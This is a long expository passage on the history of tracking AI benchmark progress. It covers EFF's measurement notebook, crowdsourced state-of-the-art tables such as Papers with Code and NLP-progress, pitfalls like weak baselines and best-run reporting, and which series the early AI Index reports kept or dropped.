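The eleven problems tagged "safety" had five metrics between them. All five were benchmarks for detecting pedestrians, which matters for self-driving cars, and none had any measurements yet. A detector can miss fewer pedestrians by raising more false alarms, so its performance is a curve rather than a single number. Eckersley and Nasser had not yet decided how to plot it.

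The notebook could therefore show a policymaker that systems played Breakout better than people, but not whether those systems were becoming safer or easier to explain. The gaps were still useful, because the team wanted researchers to use the list to find problems that needed new data sets. Rating lists and contest results can't be used this way, because they only include tasks that somebody already knows how to score.

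The notebook also didn't track the speed or efficiency of training, although the team said it would have liked to. Its curves can't separate algorithmic progress from the effects of using faster or more hardware.

### How the notebook handled revised tests

When researchers replaced a benchmark with a new edition, Eckersley and Nasser usually kept the two as separate metrics and drew both on one chart. They did this for VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Researchers had good reason to revise VQA, because a system that didn't see the pictures could still answer many of the questions. On a version of the first edition that used artificial scenes, one such "blind" system answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for the best system.

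On real photographs, the best score on the first edition reached 66.5 percent in June 2016 and stayed there. Scores on the second edition start at 54.2 and 62.3 percent in December 2016 and reach 70.3 percent in July 2017. A single line joining the two editions would have wrongly shown performance falling by about four points. But separate lines can mislead too, because the first suggests a year of stagnation when researchers had largely moved to the second edition.

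The notebook has enough data to connect the two editions, although Eckersley and Nasser did not do so. These are the scores from their September 2017 version:

| System | VQA 1.0 | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | 58.2% | 54.2% |
| MCB | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Up-Down | – | 70.3% |

The first two systems are about eight points apart on both editions, so a point on one edition equals roughly a point on the other. Scores are about four points lower on the second edition, so Up-Down's score converts to about 75 percent on the first. The best score would then have risen steadily, by about eight points from May 2015 to June 2016 and another eight by July 2017.

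This is an unusually good link, since both systems scored in the middle of the range on both tests. But it depends heavily on the entry for MCB, which the notebook calls "MCB 7 att." on the first edition and "MCB" on the second, so these may be different versions. If the second version would have scored two points lower on the first edition, Up-Down's converted score would drop to about 71 percent, and progress in the second period would be only about half as fast.

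The project treated translation the same way, using BLEU scores. BLEU rates a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a professional's translation. Eckersley and Nasser regarded it as a convenient substitute for human judgement. On the 2014 set of news articles, the best English-to-German score rose from 20.7 to 26.4 in just over three years. Code in the archived notebook adds a second series for the 2015 articles to the same chart, with no conversion between the two.

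The Loebner Prize for conversation programs was harder to deal with because its questions changed every year. Judges rated each answer as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. Eckersley and Nasser plotted all three years as one series but warned that the metric was "not stable". Their proposal to retest successful earlier entrants would have supplied the missing link. Some programs did return, with these scores:

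| Program | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 89.2% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Izar | 88.3% | 76.7% | – |
| Mitsuku | 88.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Tutor | 80.8% | – | 78.3% |

All three programs that competed in both 2014 and 2015 scored lower the second time, by an average of 10 points. Programmers seldom make their programs that much worse, so the 2015 questions or judges were probably tougher. The best score of each year, which went from 89 to 83 to 90 percent, is therefore weak evidence about progress.

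For chess, Eckersley and Nasser instead combined SSDF's ratings with some from CCRL, which uses a different scale, and added a rating for Deep Blue from Quora, a question-and-answer site. The table lists Rybka 1.1 at 2995 in May 2006, from CCRL, and Rybka 1.2 at 2902 that December, from SSDF. At least part of the apparent 93-point drop comes from the change of list and computer. Deep Blue's 2725 is 307 points above the SSDF leader at the end of 1997, but the two ratings come from different pools of games.

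The notebook's metrics don't include PASCAL VOC or any other object-detection curve. The program that imported Benenson's tables skipped 34 VOC results, printing them under the heading "not yet imported". Their scores were in "mAP" (mean average precision), while the body-pose results it didn't skip were in percent, so the program may not have supported that unit. The printed messages still contain the VOC scores.

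### Dates and errors

Researchers often revise a paper after publishing it online, which makes a result hard to date. Eckersley and Nasser's rule was to use the date of the first version if the score stayed the same. If a revision improved the score, contributors were to enter the original score and date, or add a separate entry for each version that mattered. Eckersley and Nasser admitted they had not carefully checked the dates of roughly the first 100 measurements. From then on, a link to a specific version meant that somebody had checked the date.

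The speech table shows how such errors can distort a curve. It lists an error rate of 6.3 percent from a Microsoft paper in September 2016, 5.8 percent from a second paper in December, and 6.2 percent from the first paper again in February 2017. In date order, these results make Microsoft's systems appear to have become worse over the winter.

Many dates were also less exact than they looked. Most of the older results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are dated 1 July, which is probably a placeholder for results known only by year. Many speech results are dated the 23rd of a month. Such dates are good enough for plotting progress over ten years, but not for telling which of two systems came first in the same year.

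Merging several collections also created duplicates. The speech table lists Deep Speech's 12.6 percent error rate twice, with different descriptions and dates 16 days apart. The Atari list includes both "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", so its 58 metrics cover 57 games.

The team corrected some mistakes. In the August version, two systems have identical scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In the September version, one of those systems has 78.7 percent for exact answers instead of 77.7, which suggests that somebody had first copied the wrong line.

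Missing results are harder to notice. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, the best recorded score is 96.53 percent, from February 2015, and none of the nearly 30 later entries beats it. The team didn't require contributors to enter only record scores, and it could have missed better ones, so this may not be a real plateau. A result of 96.35 percent from February 2017 is in the September version but not the August one, so even a near-record could take more than half a year to appear.

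Edits could change the number of solved metrics without any new progress. Between August and September, the Hutter Prize metric, which measures how well a system predicts English text, went from "not solved" to "solved". Its best result, 1.27 bits per character, dates from March and is just inside Shannon's human range of 0.6 to 1.3. Someone must have added an older result or changed the target, so the rise from 61 to 62 solved metrics doesn't reflect an advance in that month.

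### The end of the project

The notebook was still growing in September 2017. The version with results up to 20 September has 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements, 66 more measurements than about a month earlier. The new problem and all five new metrics concern school science exams. The archived page lists scores of 34 to 61 percent on four multiple-choice tests, which staff at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence reported for their own system. The English-to-German series for 2015 was added later.

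EFF later added a notice to the page saying that the project was active during 2017, that nobody has updated it since, and that EFF keeps it online for historical interest. The notice does not give a reason for stopping.

The project's early plans depended heavily on outside help. Answering a question about missing data sets, Eckersley and Nasser wrote that there were "a tiny number of us" and asked readers to send additions. They hoped that a coalition of organisations would turn the notebook into a self-sustaining community project. The number of named contributors besides Eckersley and Nasser rose from two in an early version to four in September. A record that depends on volunteers tends to grow in the areas they study. One of the new contributors was Yann Bayle, whose own paper supplied the data set and the leading score for a metric on recognising instrumental music.

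The project's public code repository remained online. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an automatically generated listing from 2026, dates the repository's last change to about five years earlier. If that is right, somebody edited the files around 2021, though EFF's notice suggests that the edit didn't add any results. The documentation for *sota extractor*, a program that collected results for the website Papers with Code, lists EFF's measurements among the program's sources.

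## How reliable were crowdsourced state-of-the-art tables?

A state-of-the-art table lists published scores on a benchmark, usually with the best at the top and a link to the paper that reported each one. EFF built much of its notebook from such tables, which volunteers filled in from research papers. Volunteers could cover far more benchmarks than a contest organiser could, but they copied the scores without re-running the systems.

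### How a score got into a table

Rodrigo Benenson started *Who is the best at X?*, a set of computer vision results tables also called "Are we there yet?", after seeing too many papers that left out the best existing methods. Dozens of people contributed results, and Benenson checked each entry once. The tables ranged from 50 results for MNIST to three for some parts of PASCAL VOC. Gabriel Synnaeve's speech table on GitHub followed Benenson's example and invited readers to correct it.

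Sebastian Ruder, a language processing researcher, did the same for that field with NLP-progress. In the launch post, *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder complained that an older wiki was out of date and that EFF and the AI Index covered only a few language tasks. The project's guidelines, in *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, favoured results from published papers. Contributors could add a benchmark only if researchers had used it in at least one paper besides the one that introduced it, and they had to enter at least two results. RepositoryStats' *sebastianruder / NLP-progress* dates the project to June 2018 and counts 805 changes, the last around 2024.

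The largest collection was Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software and to tables of results. Its import tool dates to December 2018, according to Papers with Code's *The SOTA extractor pipeline* (2018). The tool imported EFF's measurements, NLP-progress and several other collections, according to the *sota extractor* documentation.

The tool also imported results for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. SQuAD's organisers kept the test questions hidden and calculated the scores themselves, so every system faced the same test under the same rules. For copied scores, however, the researchers who built each system had also run the test and chosen its conditions. Papers with Code later tried to make more scores comparable through its *sotabench-eval* package, which used shared code to score models' predictions.

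The import tool's format had fields for a result's system, paper, date, software and score, but none for the training data, the number of runs or the margin of error. A reader therefore could not tell from an entry alone how carefully someone had measured the score.

### Missing papers

Simon Ott and colleagues, in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, estimated how many record results Papers with Code had missed. They picked 20 data sets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 of the citing papers, 14 reported a record score. At that rate, about 291 of all the papers would have reported one. Papers with Code included record results from 95, or about a third.

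The estimate is rough because it depends on only 14 papers. Given sampling error alone, the site could have included anywhere from about 20 to 54 percent of record-setting papers. Even at the upper end, it would have missed almost half of them.

Tables also fell behind when their owners lost interest. The newest entries in Benenson's *Classification datasets results* are from 2016.

### Different training data and test conditions

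Synnaeve's table shows how much training data can matter. It lists Deep Speech with an error rate of 12.6 percent on Switchboard, with a note giving the rate as 25.9 percent when the system was trained only on Switchboard recordings. Synnaeve warned above several tables that systems might have used extra data. For PASCAL VOC, Benenson kept separate tables for systems that used only the contest's photographs and systems that could use any photographs.

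Differences in the test are harder to spot. In Benenson's MNIST table, one entry has an error rate of 14.53 percent, while the other 49 are all at 1.5 percent or below. The same paper ranks third of 18 on another benchmark, STL-10, so a poor method is unlikely to explain the high error rate. Its developers probably used a harder version of the digits, or someone miscopied the score. The tables also mix human scores with those of programs. On CIFAR-10, a score of 94 percent from sorting the pictures by hand ranks fourth of 49.

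Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that such differences had distorted results across the field of metric learning. Researchers in this field train a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a user can search for other photographs of the same kind of bird or car. They usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, and some of these networks perform better than others before any further training. On a benchmark of bird photographs, GoogLeNet scored 41 percent and ResNet50 scored 49 percent. In a widely cited 2017 paper, researchers reported huge gains after testing their own method on ResNet50 and comparing it with rival methods that used GoogLeNet.

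Some differences were not in the papers. One 2019 method kept part of the network fixed during training. A comment in its code put the benefit at two points on the bird benchmark, but the paper did not mention this.

### The best of several runs

Networks start training from random values, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time. If researchers report only their best run, part of the score is luck. Judging from the margins of error Musgrave and colleagues give for their own tests, scores on the bird benchmark typically varied by nearly half a point around the average. The best of ten runs would then be about 0.7 points above the average, even if the method hadn't improved.

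Published gains in metric learning were often only a few points, and most papers gave no margin of error. The same was true of vision more widely. Only ten of the 165 results in Benenson's five full classification tables have a margin of error, and all ten are on STL-10.

Most metric-learning researchers also measured accuracy on the test pictures at intervals during training and published the highest figure. They tuned their methods' settings on the same pictures. This makes small gains hard to trust, though it doesn't always create false progress. Recht and colleagues found that newer ImageNet models kept their lead over older ones when tested on new photographs.

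Speech researchers often lowered their error rates by combining several networks. In a copy of Synnaeve's table from around early 2019, the best Switchboard score is 5.0 percent, for a combination whose single systems reached 5.6 percent. That difference is larger than the gap between first and fifth place in the table. Combining networks is a legitimate method, but a lower score may reflect more computing rather than a better network.

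### Weak comparison systems

Researchers usually present a new method by its gain over an existing one, called the baseline, so a badly built baseline makes the gain look larger. Ruder gave the example of ten papers submitted to one conference in 2018, all about predicting words in the same collection of text. Their metric was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a system has left to choose from. According to *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), the best baselines in the ten papers differed by more than 50 points, although all the researchers could have used the same one.

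Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, showed how this can affect a field over a decade. They studied text retrieval, which means finding documents relevant to a query. NIST had been running regular retrieval contests, called TREC, since the 1990s, and researchers kept using the old collections of documents and queries.

Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues describe their survey in a shorter account, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. They went through the papers of two conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008, and tabulated the baseline and improved scores in 108 of them. The main metric was mean average precision, which is also used in object detection, but here it was applied to ranked documents instead of boxes.

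Scores on the standard retrieval task showed no upward trend. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic system in the original contest, even though later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. On one collection, the free search program Terrier scored 0.248, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

The individual gains could still be real. Suppose one team improves a baseline from 0.20 to 0.23, and two years later another team improves a different baseline by the same amount. Both gains are 15 percent and may be statistically significant, but the best score hasn't changed. Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines were often worse than the median system in the original contest. Researchers had also used 83 different test collections, many of them parts or combinations of 11 original ones, which made the lack of progress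 hard to notice.

Scores did rise on one related task, finding the most useful web pages on a topic. This suggests that the survey could detect progress where it existed.

In another study, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber tested whether the contest entries themselves had improved. They ran five public search programs, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, then compared each year's entries with the programs' results. Because the programs stayed fixed, they made different years comparable, much as GNU Go did for Go ratings. Neither the median entry nor the best ones had improved overall.

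Armstrong and colleagues built a shared online database of results so that reviewers could see whether a gain was measured against a weak baseline. Lin (2018) argued that language researchers already had something similar, because they repeat the same list of leading results from paper to paper. Reviewers in that field would probably reject a paper that compared its method only with hand-picked alternatives.

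But copying results can also preserve a bad baseline. In metric learning, researchers often compared new methods with two older ones, contrastive loss and triplet loss. Contrastive loss trains a network on pairs of pictures, and triplet loss trains it on groups of three. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for these methods to a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the available data. From a batch of 32 pictures, its version of contrastive loss would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later researchers cited the low scores instead of running the old methods properly.

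Musgrave and colleagues re-ran 13 methods, plus a variant of one of them, with the same network and the same treatment of the pictures. They tuned each method without using the test pictures, then trained it ten times and averaged the scores. This table gives the percentage of test pictures whose nearest match was of the right kind:

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
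| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

In many papers, researchers had reported scores more than twice as high as those of contrastive loss. In the re-run, none of the newer methods beat contrastive loss on birds. The best of them made about 20 percent fewer errors than contrastive loss on cars and 11 percent fewer on products. Musgrave and colleagues called the improvement over the years "marginal at best". That seems slightly harsh for cars, but the gains were far smaller than the published ones.

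The re-run also has limits, since a different setup can favour different methods. FastAP, for example, did much better when the team trained it on larger batches of pictures. The results also concern only the training methods. Researchers had moved to better networks over the same years, so part of the rise in published scores was probably real. Readers of a state-of-the-art table can therefore attribute a real improvement to the wrong change.

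### What thousands of tables made possible

Despite their faults, the tables let researchers study many benchmarks at once. Ott and colleagues used Papers with Code to analyse 3,765 vision and language benchmarks covering 947 tasks. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Papers missing from the tables explain some of the gaps, but many benchmarks were probably never used much.

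To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total rise:

r<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i−1</sub>) / (M − A)

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the new record, R<sub>i−1</sub> the previous one, A the first score and M the last record. If the best score goes from 60 to 65 and then to 80 percent, the two steps are 25 and 75 percent of the total rise. A benchmark that went from 60 to 60.5 and then to 62 would give the same shares. The measure therefore shows when progress happened on each benchmark, but not how large it was.

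They also sorted record curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. About 43 percent rose fairly steadily, 35 percent rose early and then levelled off, and 22 percent stayed nearly flat before a late jump. They concluded that progress was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. Some of those bursts may be artefacts, because a table missing the intermediate records would produce the same shape.

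In another analysis, Ott and colleagues tracked benchmarks from creation to abandonment. Researchers created language benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, and many of these had no new records from 2019. The analysis counted a benchmark as disbanded from the year of its last result. Few were disbanded before 2020, and the number peaked in 2021. But the data ended soon afterwards, so some benchmarks counted as disbanded in 2021 may have had later results.

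The team compared 20 of the most used data sets from 2018 with 20 of the least used. Seven of the most used had their own leaderboard, while none of the least used did. This fits the idea that a public leaderboard attracts researchers, though the creators of a promising data set may also be more likely to set one up.

The data needed a lot of cleaning before analysis. Contributors had recorded 87 of the 749 metrics inconsistently, so a higher number meant a better result on one benchmark and a worse one on another. A program that selected the highest score would sometimes have picked the worst system.

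### Extracting results automatically

Copying results by hand was slow, and by 2019 researchers were posting more than 33,000 machine-learning papers a year. *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards* describes a program that Hou, Jochim and colleagues built to extract results from natural language processing papers. Kardas and colleagues later built AxCell to do the same job, and Papers with Code used it on its site.

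AxCell first looks for tables of results in a paper's source files. It labels each cell as a data set, metric, model or something else, then uses the surrounding text to match each number to a known leaderboard. Finally, it discards results for other people's systems and keeps only the paper's best score on each leaderboard. Keeping only the best score makes the tables tidier but adds another round of selecting the highest number.

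Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers, on 2,802 results that people had labelled for Papers with Code. A result counted as correct only if the task, data set, metric and score were all right. AxCell found 23 percent of the labelled results, and 37 percent of the results it extracted were correct. On a smaller test, its score combining these two measures was 25.8, compared with 7.5 for the program by Hou and colleagues.

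AxCell was far too unreliable to run unsupervised, so Papers with Code used it to help human reviewers. A reviewer pointed to a number in a paper, and AxCell suggested five leaderboards where the number might belong. In tests where people had already labelled the table cells, the right leaderboard was among the five for up to 85 percent of speech results and 97 percent of image segmentation results.

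### The end of Papers with Code

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, a page from a would-be successor, says the site closed on 24 or 25 July and then redirected visitors to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face added a list of trending papers with links to their code, according to Coursera, but this does not replace the tables of results.

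The data are still available under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Papers with Code had published downloadable files of its papers, code links, data sets, methods and results, with the results in the import tool's format. Researchers can still use these files to study the years up to 2025, but the files contain the gaps and errors that Ott and colleagues found.

Volunteers have continued some of the tables. OpenCodePapers' *speech recognition on librispeech test clean* includes results from August 2025, after Papers with Code closed. Its lowest error rate is 0.985 percent, from a paper on medical speech recognition, and the next two are both 1.17 percent. The scores are still copied from papers, and the differences near the top are so small that details of training and scoring could easily change the order. Another developer has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers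 and extract the results, and has been checking the results by hand, as Papers with Code did with those from AxCell.

Other groups now calculate the scores themselves. By October 2025, the organisers of the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) had tested more than 60 speech recognition models from 18 organisations on ten data sets and published their code so that others could check the results or add models. When they add a data set, they can also run the existing models on it. This gives them results for the same models on old and new tests, which copied tables usually lacked.

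## What did the first AI Index reports track, and what did they drop?

The AI Index is a yearly report on AI, based at Stanford University and written for both researchers and people outside the field. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived it and formed a committee with Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark of OpenAI, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. Shoham said that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) wrote that even people working in AI struggled to keep track of the field, and outsiders found it harder still.

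The first AI Index report, published in November 2017, included eight series of test results. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) listed refreshing the previous year's measures as one of its two aims, but updated only three of the eight. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* brought back two of the other five and dropped two of the three updated in 2018. Only one series, ImageNet, appeared in all three editions.

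### What happened to each series

The table covers the performance series in the first three editions. The ImageNet scores are the contest winners', and the first VQA score is worked out from a later edition. A dash means no figure appears in the text of the 2018 and 2019 editions.

| Series | First edition | Data source | First value | Last value by 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
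| Photograph labelling (ImageNet) | 2017 | Contest, then papers | 71.8% (2010) | 97.7% (2017) | Continued on other photographs |
| Questions about photographs (VQA) | 2017 | VQA contest | About 55% (2015) | 75.3% (2019) | Missing in 2018, back in 2019 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | 2017 | Organisers' leaderboard | 67 (2016) | 95 (2019) | Missing in 2018, back in 2019 |
| Sentence parsing | 2017 | Papers, NLP-progress | – | 9 points above 2003 (2018) | Vanished in 2019 |
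| English–German translation (BLEU) | 2017 | Translation contest | – | 3.5 times the 2008 score (2018) | Replaced in 2019 |
| Telephone speech (Switchboard) | 2017 | Papers | – | – | Vanished in 2018, other speech tests in 2021 |
| SAT solving | 2017 | Re-run of contest solvers | – | – | Vanished in 2018, new analysis in 2021 |
| Theorem proving | 2017 | TPTP | – | – | Vanished in 2018, new analysis in 2021 |
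| Outlining objects (COCO) | 2018 | COCO leaderboard | About 28% (2015) | About 48% (2018) | Vanished in 2019 |
| ImageNet training time | 2018 | Papers | 60 minutes (2017) | 3.7 minutes (2018) | Replaced in 2019 |
| School science questions (ARC Easy) | 2018 | Allen Institute | 63% (2018) | 85.4% (2019) | Vanished by 2021 |
| Harder science questions (ARC Challenge) | 2018 | Allen Institute | 27% (2018) | 67.7% (2019) | Vanished by 2021 |
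| Nine language tasks (GLUE) | 2018 | GLUE leaderboard | – | Above the human baseline (2019) | Replaced by SuperGLUE |
| Harder language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 2019 | SuperGLUE leaderboard | – | 88.9 (2019) | Continued |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 2019 | Organisers' leaderboard | 62 (2018) | 90 (2019) | Continued |
| Commercial translation (hLEPOR) | 2019 | Intento, a company | – | – | Vanished by 2021 |
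| ImageNet training time on rented computers | 2019 | DAWNBench, MLPerf | About 3 hours (2017) | 88 seconds (2019) | Replaced by 2021 |
| ImageNet training cost | 2019 | DAWNBench | $2,323 (2017) | $12 (2018) | Continued |
| Generating images (CIFAR-10) | 2019 | Papers with Code | – | – | Replaced by another image set |
| Labelling every pixel (Cityscapes) | 2019 | Papers with Code | – | – | Continued |
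| Finding activities in videos (ActivityNet) | 2019 | ActivityNet contest | – | – | Continued |
| Learning handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 2019 | Its creators' progress report | – | – | Vanished by 2021 |
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 2019 | OpenAI | 1 (2012) | 300,000 times as much | Vanished by 2021 |

The performance chapters don't explain why the reports dropped some series. Teams kept setting records on VQA and SQuAD in 2018, so those two can't have been dropped for lack of results. The SAT chart was harder to update, since someone had to run the new solvers.

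A task could be missing from an edition without having been discontinued, and the missing year's score can sometimes be recovered. The best VQA score rose by 2.85 points to 75.28 percent in 2019, so it must have been about 72.4 percent in 2018. EFF's notebook had ended at 70.3 percent in July 2017. Combining the two sources gives a score for each year from 2017 to 2019, though neither project published the full series.

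### ImageNet after the contest

After the ImageNet contest ended, Shoham and colleagues tracked scores on the validation photographs from the 2012 contest, which researchers use to check their systems during development. The labels for these photographs are public, unlike those for the contest's test photographs. Most papers on photograph labelling included a score on this set, so the team could continue the record by reading papers.

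Shoham and colleagues took a prominent result for each year, from AlexNet in 2012 to a Google system called GPipe in November 2018, and drew the scores as a second curve on the contest chart. The two curves overlap from 2012 to 2017, and several of the results come from papers describing contest winners, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Readers could therefore see both sets of scores for closely related systems, a much better link than most benchmark changes allow. They concluded that the end of a contest makes progress harder to follow, but that open data can preserve continuity with "some finessing".

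The main risk is that researchers can tune their systems to photographs whose labels they can see. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) describes scores on the secret photographs as not significantly different from scores on those with visible labels. This is reassuring about the contest years, but without the secret labels, nobody could repeat the comparison for later systems.

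In 2019 the AI Index also changed its main chart to count only a system's first guess for each photograph. It moved the scores based on five guesses, the number the contest had allowed, to an appendix. This left more room for improvement. In the 2021 edition, the best system without extra training data had an error rate of 2.1 percent with five guesses and 13.5 percent with one. Some of that extra room is not very meaningful, because when a photograph shows several objects, a system can be marked wrong for first naming one that isn't the labeled object.

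From 2019 the charts also separated systems trained only on ImageNet from those also trained on other pictures, such as photographs from Instagram. By January 2021 the best one-guess scores were 86.5 percent without extra data and 90.2 percent with it. A single curve would have combined gains from better methods with gains from more data, as the early object-detection records often did.

Two other choices in the 2021 edition affect the shape of the curve. The AI Index dated each result by the first version of a paper but took the score from the latest version. If researchers improved a system and revised their paper six months later, the better score would appear six months too early. EFF had written its dating rules to prevent this. Also, the three earliest scores came from several networks combined, while those from 2014 onwards came from single networks that processed each photograph once.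 Combined networks usually do better, so the chart probably understates the early improvement.

### New editions of VQA and SQuAD

The first AI Index, in 2017, charted results on the first edition of VQA, although the second edition had been in use for almost a year. The 2018 report had no VQA chart. The 2019 report included VQA again, with scores from the then-current contest on the second edition.

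The 2021 chart shows a single curve from 2015 to 2020, although the questions changed during that period. The AI Index reports growth of almost 40 percent since 2015, to 76.4 percent, so the curve must start at about 55 percent. In EFF's data, an early baseline system scored about 55 percent on the second edition of the questions and four points more on the first. The AI Index may therefore have used a second-edition score for the earliest point, which would make the curve consistent, but the accompanying text doesn't mention the change of edition.

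The AI Index handled SQuAD more clearly, with a separate curve for each edition on one chart. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia articles, and the answer is a short passage from the text. Its metric, the F1 score, rewards a system for including the right words and penalises extra ones. Suppose the correct answer has four words and the system gives five, of which three are right. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and

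F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67 percent

The second edition added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, so a system also had to recognise when the text contained no answer.

According to the 2021 report, systems took 25 months to pass the human baseline of 91.2 on the first edition of the test and 10 months to pass 89.5 on the second. This doesn't prove that progress had sped up, because teams started on the second edition with methods they had spent two years developing for the first, and the two tests posed different challenges. The second edition's starting score is also uncertain, since the 2019 report gives 62 for May 2018 and the 2021 report gives 66.3.

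Parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, is scored with the same F1 formula, applied to phrases instead of words. The test consists of *Wall Street Journal* sentences that people had already analysed. Early researchers often tested only on sentences of fewer than 40 words, partly because longer ones took too much computing. Shoham and colleagues therefore plotted separate curves for short sentences and for all sentences. A single curve would have made parsers seem to get worse when researchers began including long sentences. The best score on all sentences rose by nine points from 2003 to 2018, and the series then disappeared. The 2019 chapter doesn't discuss the removal, which may have happened because many language systems no longer needed parsing as a first step.

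### Language tests that lasted a year

GLUE, which averages scores on nine language tasks, shows how quickly a new series could become obsolete. Researchers released it in May 2018, and by October systems had closed about half the gap between the first published baseline and an estimated non-expert human score of about 90. They passed the human score in June 2019, the month after the release of a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Within another five months, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with a human baseline of 89.8.

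The AI Index asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how likely it was that a single model would reach 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020. The median of 127 predictions was 90 percent. The 2021 edition gives the leading score as 90.3 in January 2021, eight months after the deadline. Progress near the human baseline was slower than the first few months had suggested.

An average over many tasks can also hide weaknesses. In 2021 the AI Index warned that passing the human average on SuperGLUE did not mean beating people on every task. Sam Bowman, whose group developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the 2019 editors that researchers could now solve difficult tests almost as fast as they could invent them, yet had not solved language understanding in any satisfying way. He added that current methods had clear weaknesses but there was no fair way to quantify them yet.

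Scores on ARC's science questions also rose quickly. The Challenge set contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on searching text and the other on which words occur together. Most questions have four possible answers, so the first score of 27 percent was barely better than guessing. The best system reached 42 percent by November 2018 and 67.7 percent by September 2019. The 2021 performance chapter left out the series, although scores were still far from the maximum.

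### Why a fall in translation scores was not a decline

The translation series used results from an annual contest, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers chose a new set of news articles every year. Their rankings took a great deal of human work and compared only systems from the same year. Shoham and colleagues needed a number they could plot over time, so they instead used BLEU, a score that a program can calculate.

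BLEU compares sequences of one to four words with a human translation. Suppose the human translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote" and the system writes "The minister quit on Monday after the vote". The matches are 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 sequences of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.59, or 59 on the usual scale to 100. (It also lowers the score of translations that are too short.) One good synonym lowers the score by 41 points. Replacing "quit" with "stayed" would reverse the meaning and leave the score at 59.

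BLEU scores also depend on which articles are translated, since some are harder to translate or allow more acceptable wordings. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that scores from different texts are not properly comparable. The best scores in 2017 were well below those of 2016 but still above those of 2015. The team thought it unlikely that translation systems had got worse and attributed the fall partly to the new test articles.

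That is a reasonable conclusion, because the 2016 systems still existed and teams could have entered them again. But if new articles can lower scores sharply, they can also raise them, so the high scores of 2016 may have been partly due to easier articles. Any single year's change is therefore weak evidence. The long-term rise is more convincing because it is much larger than the yearly fluctuations. From 2008 to 2018, the English-to-German score grew 3.5-fold and the German-to-English score 2.5-fold. BLEU scores aren't proportional to translation quality, though, so these ratios don't mean that translations became 3.5 or 2.5 times as good.

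A fixed set of articles, such as the 2014 set in EFF's notebook, would have been a better basis for the chart. Researchers were still publishing results on those articles, so the AI Index could have plotted those results beside the contest scores.

In 2019 the AI Index replaced BLEU scores with results from Intento, a company that tests commercial translation services. Intento used hLEPOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. A score of 0.7 meant "almost human-level quality", a generous description of translations with a couple of mistakes per sentence. The report ranked 48 language pairs and found the fastest improvement in Chinese to English. No service had results on both scales, so readers could not link the new scores to the earlier BLEU scores.

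The AI Index's translation page once measured how well machines translate, but by 2021 it showed only the number of commercial translation services, which had grown from 8 in 2017 to 28 in 2020.

### Speech and reasoning return in 2021

The AI Index brought back speech recognition in 2021 with different tests. It replaced Switchboard's telephone conversations with LibriSpeech's audiobooks, on which error rates had fallen to 1.4 percent for the easier part and 2.6 percent for the harder part. It also added a test of identifying speakers by their voices. The report said that LibriSpeech might already be close to saturation, but it also described an experiment with recorded interviews in which error rates were much higher. Leading commercial systems made 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers.

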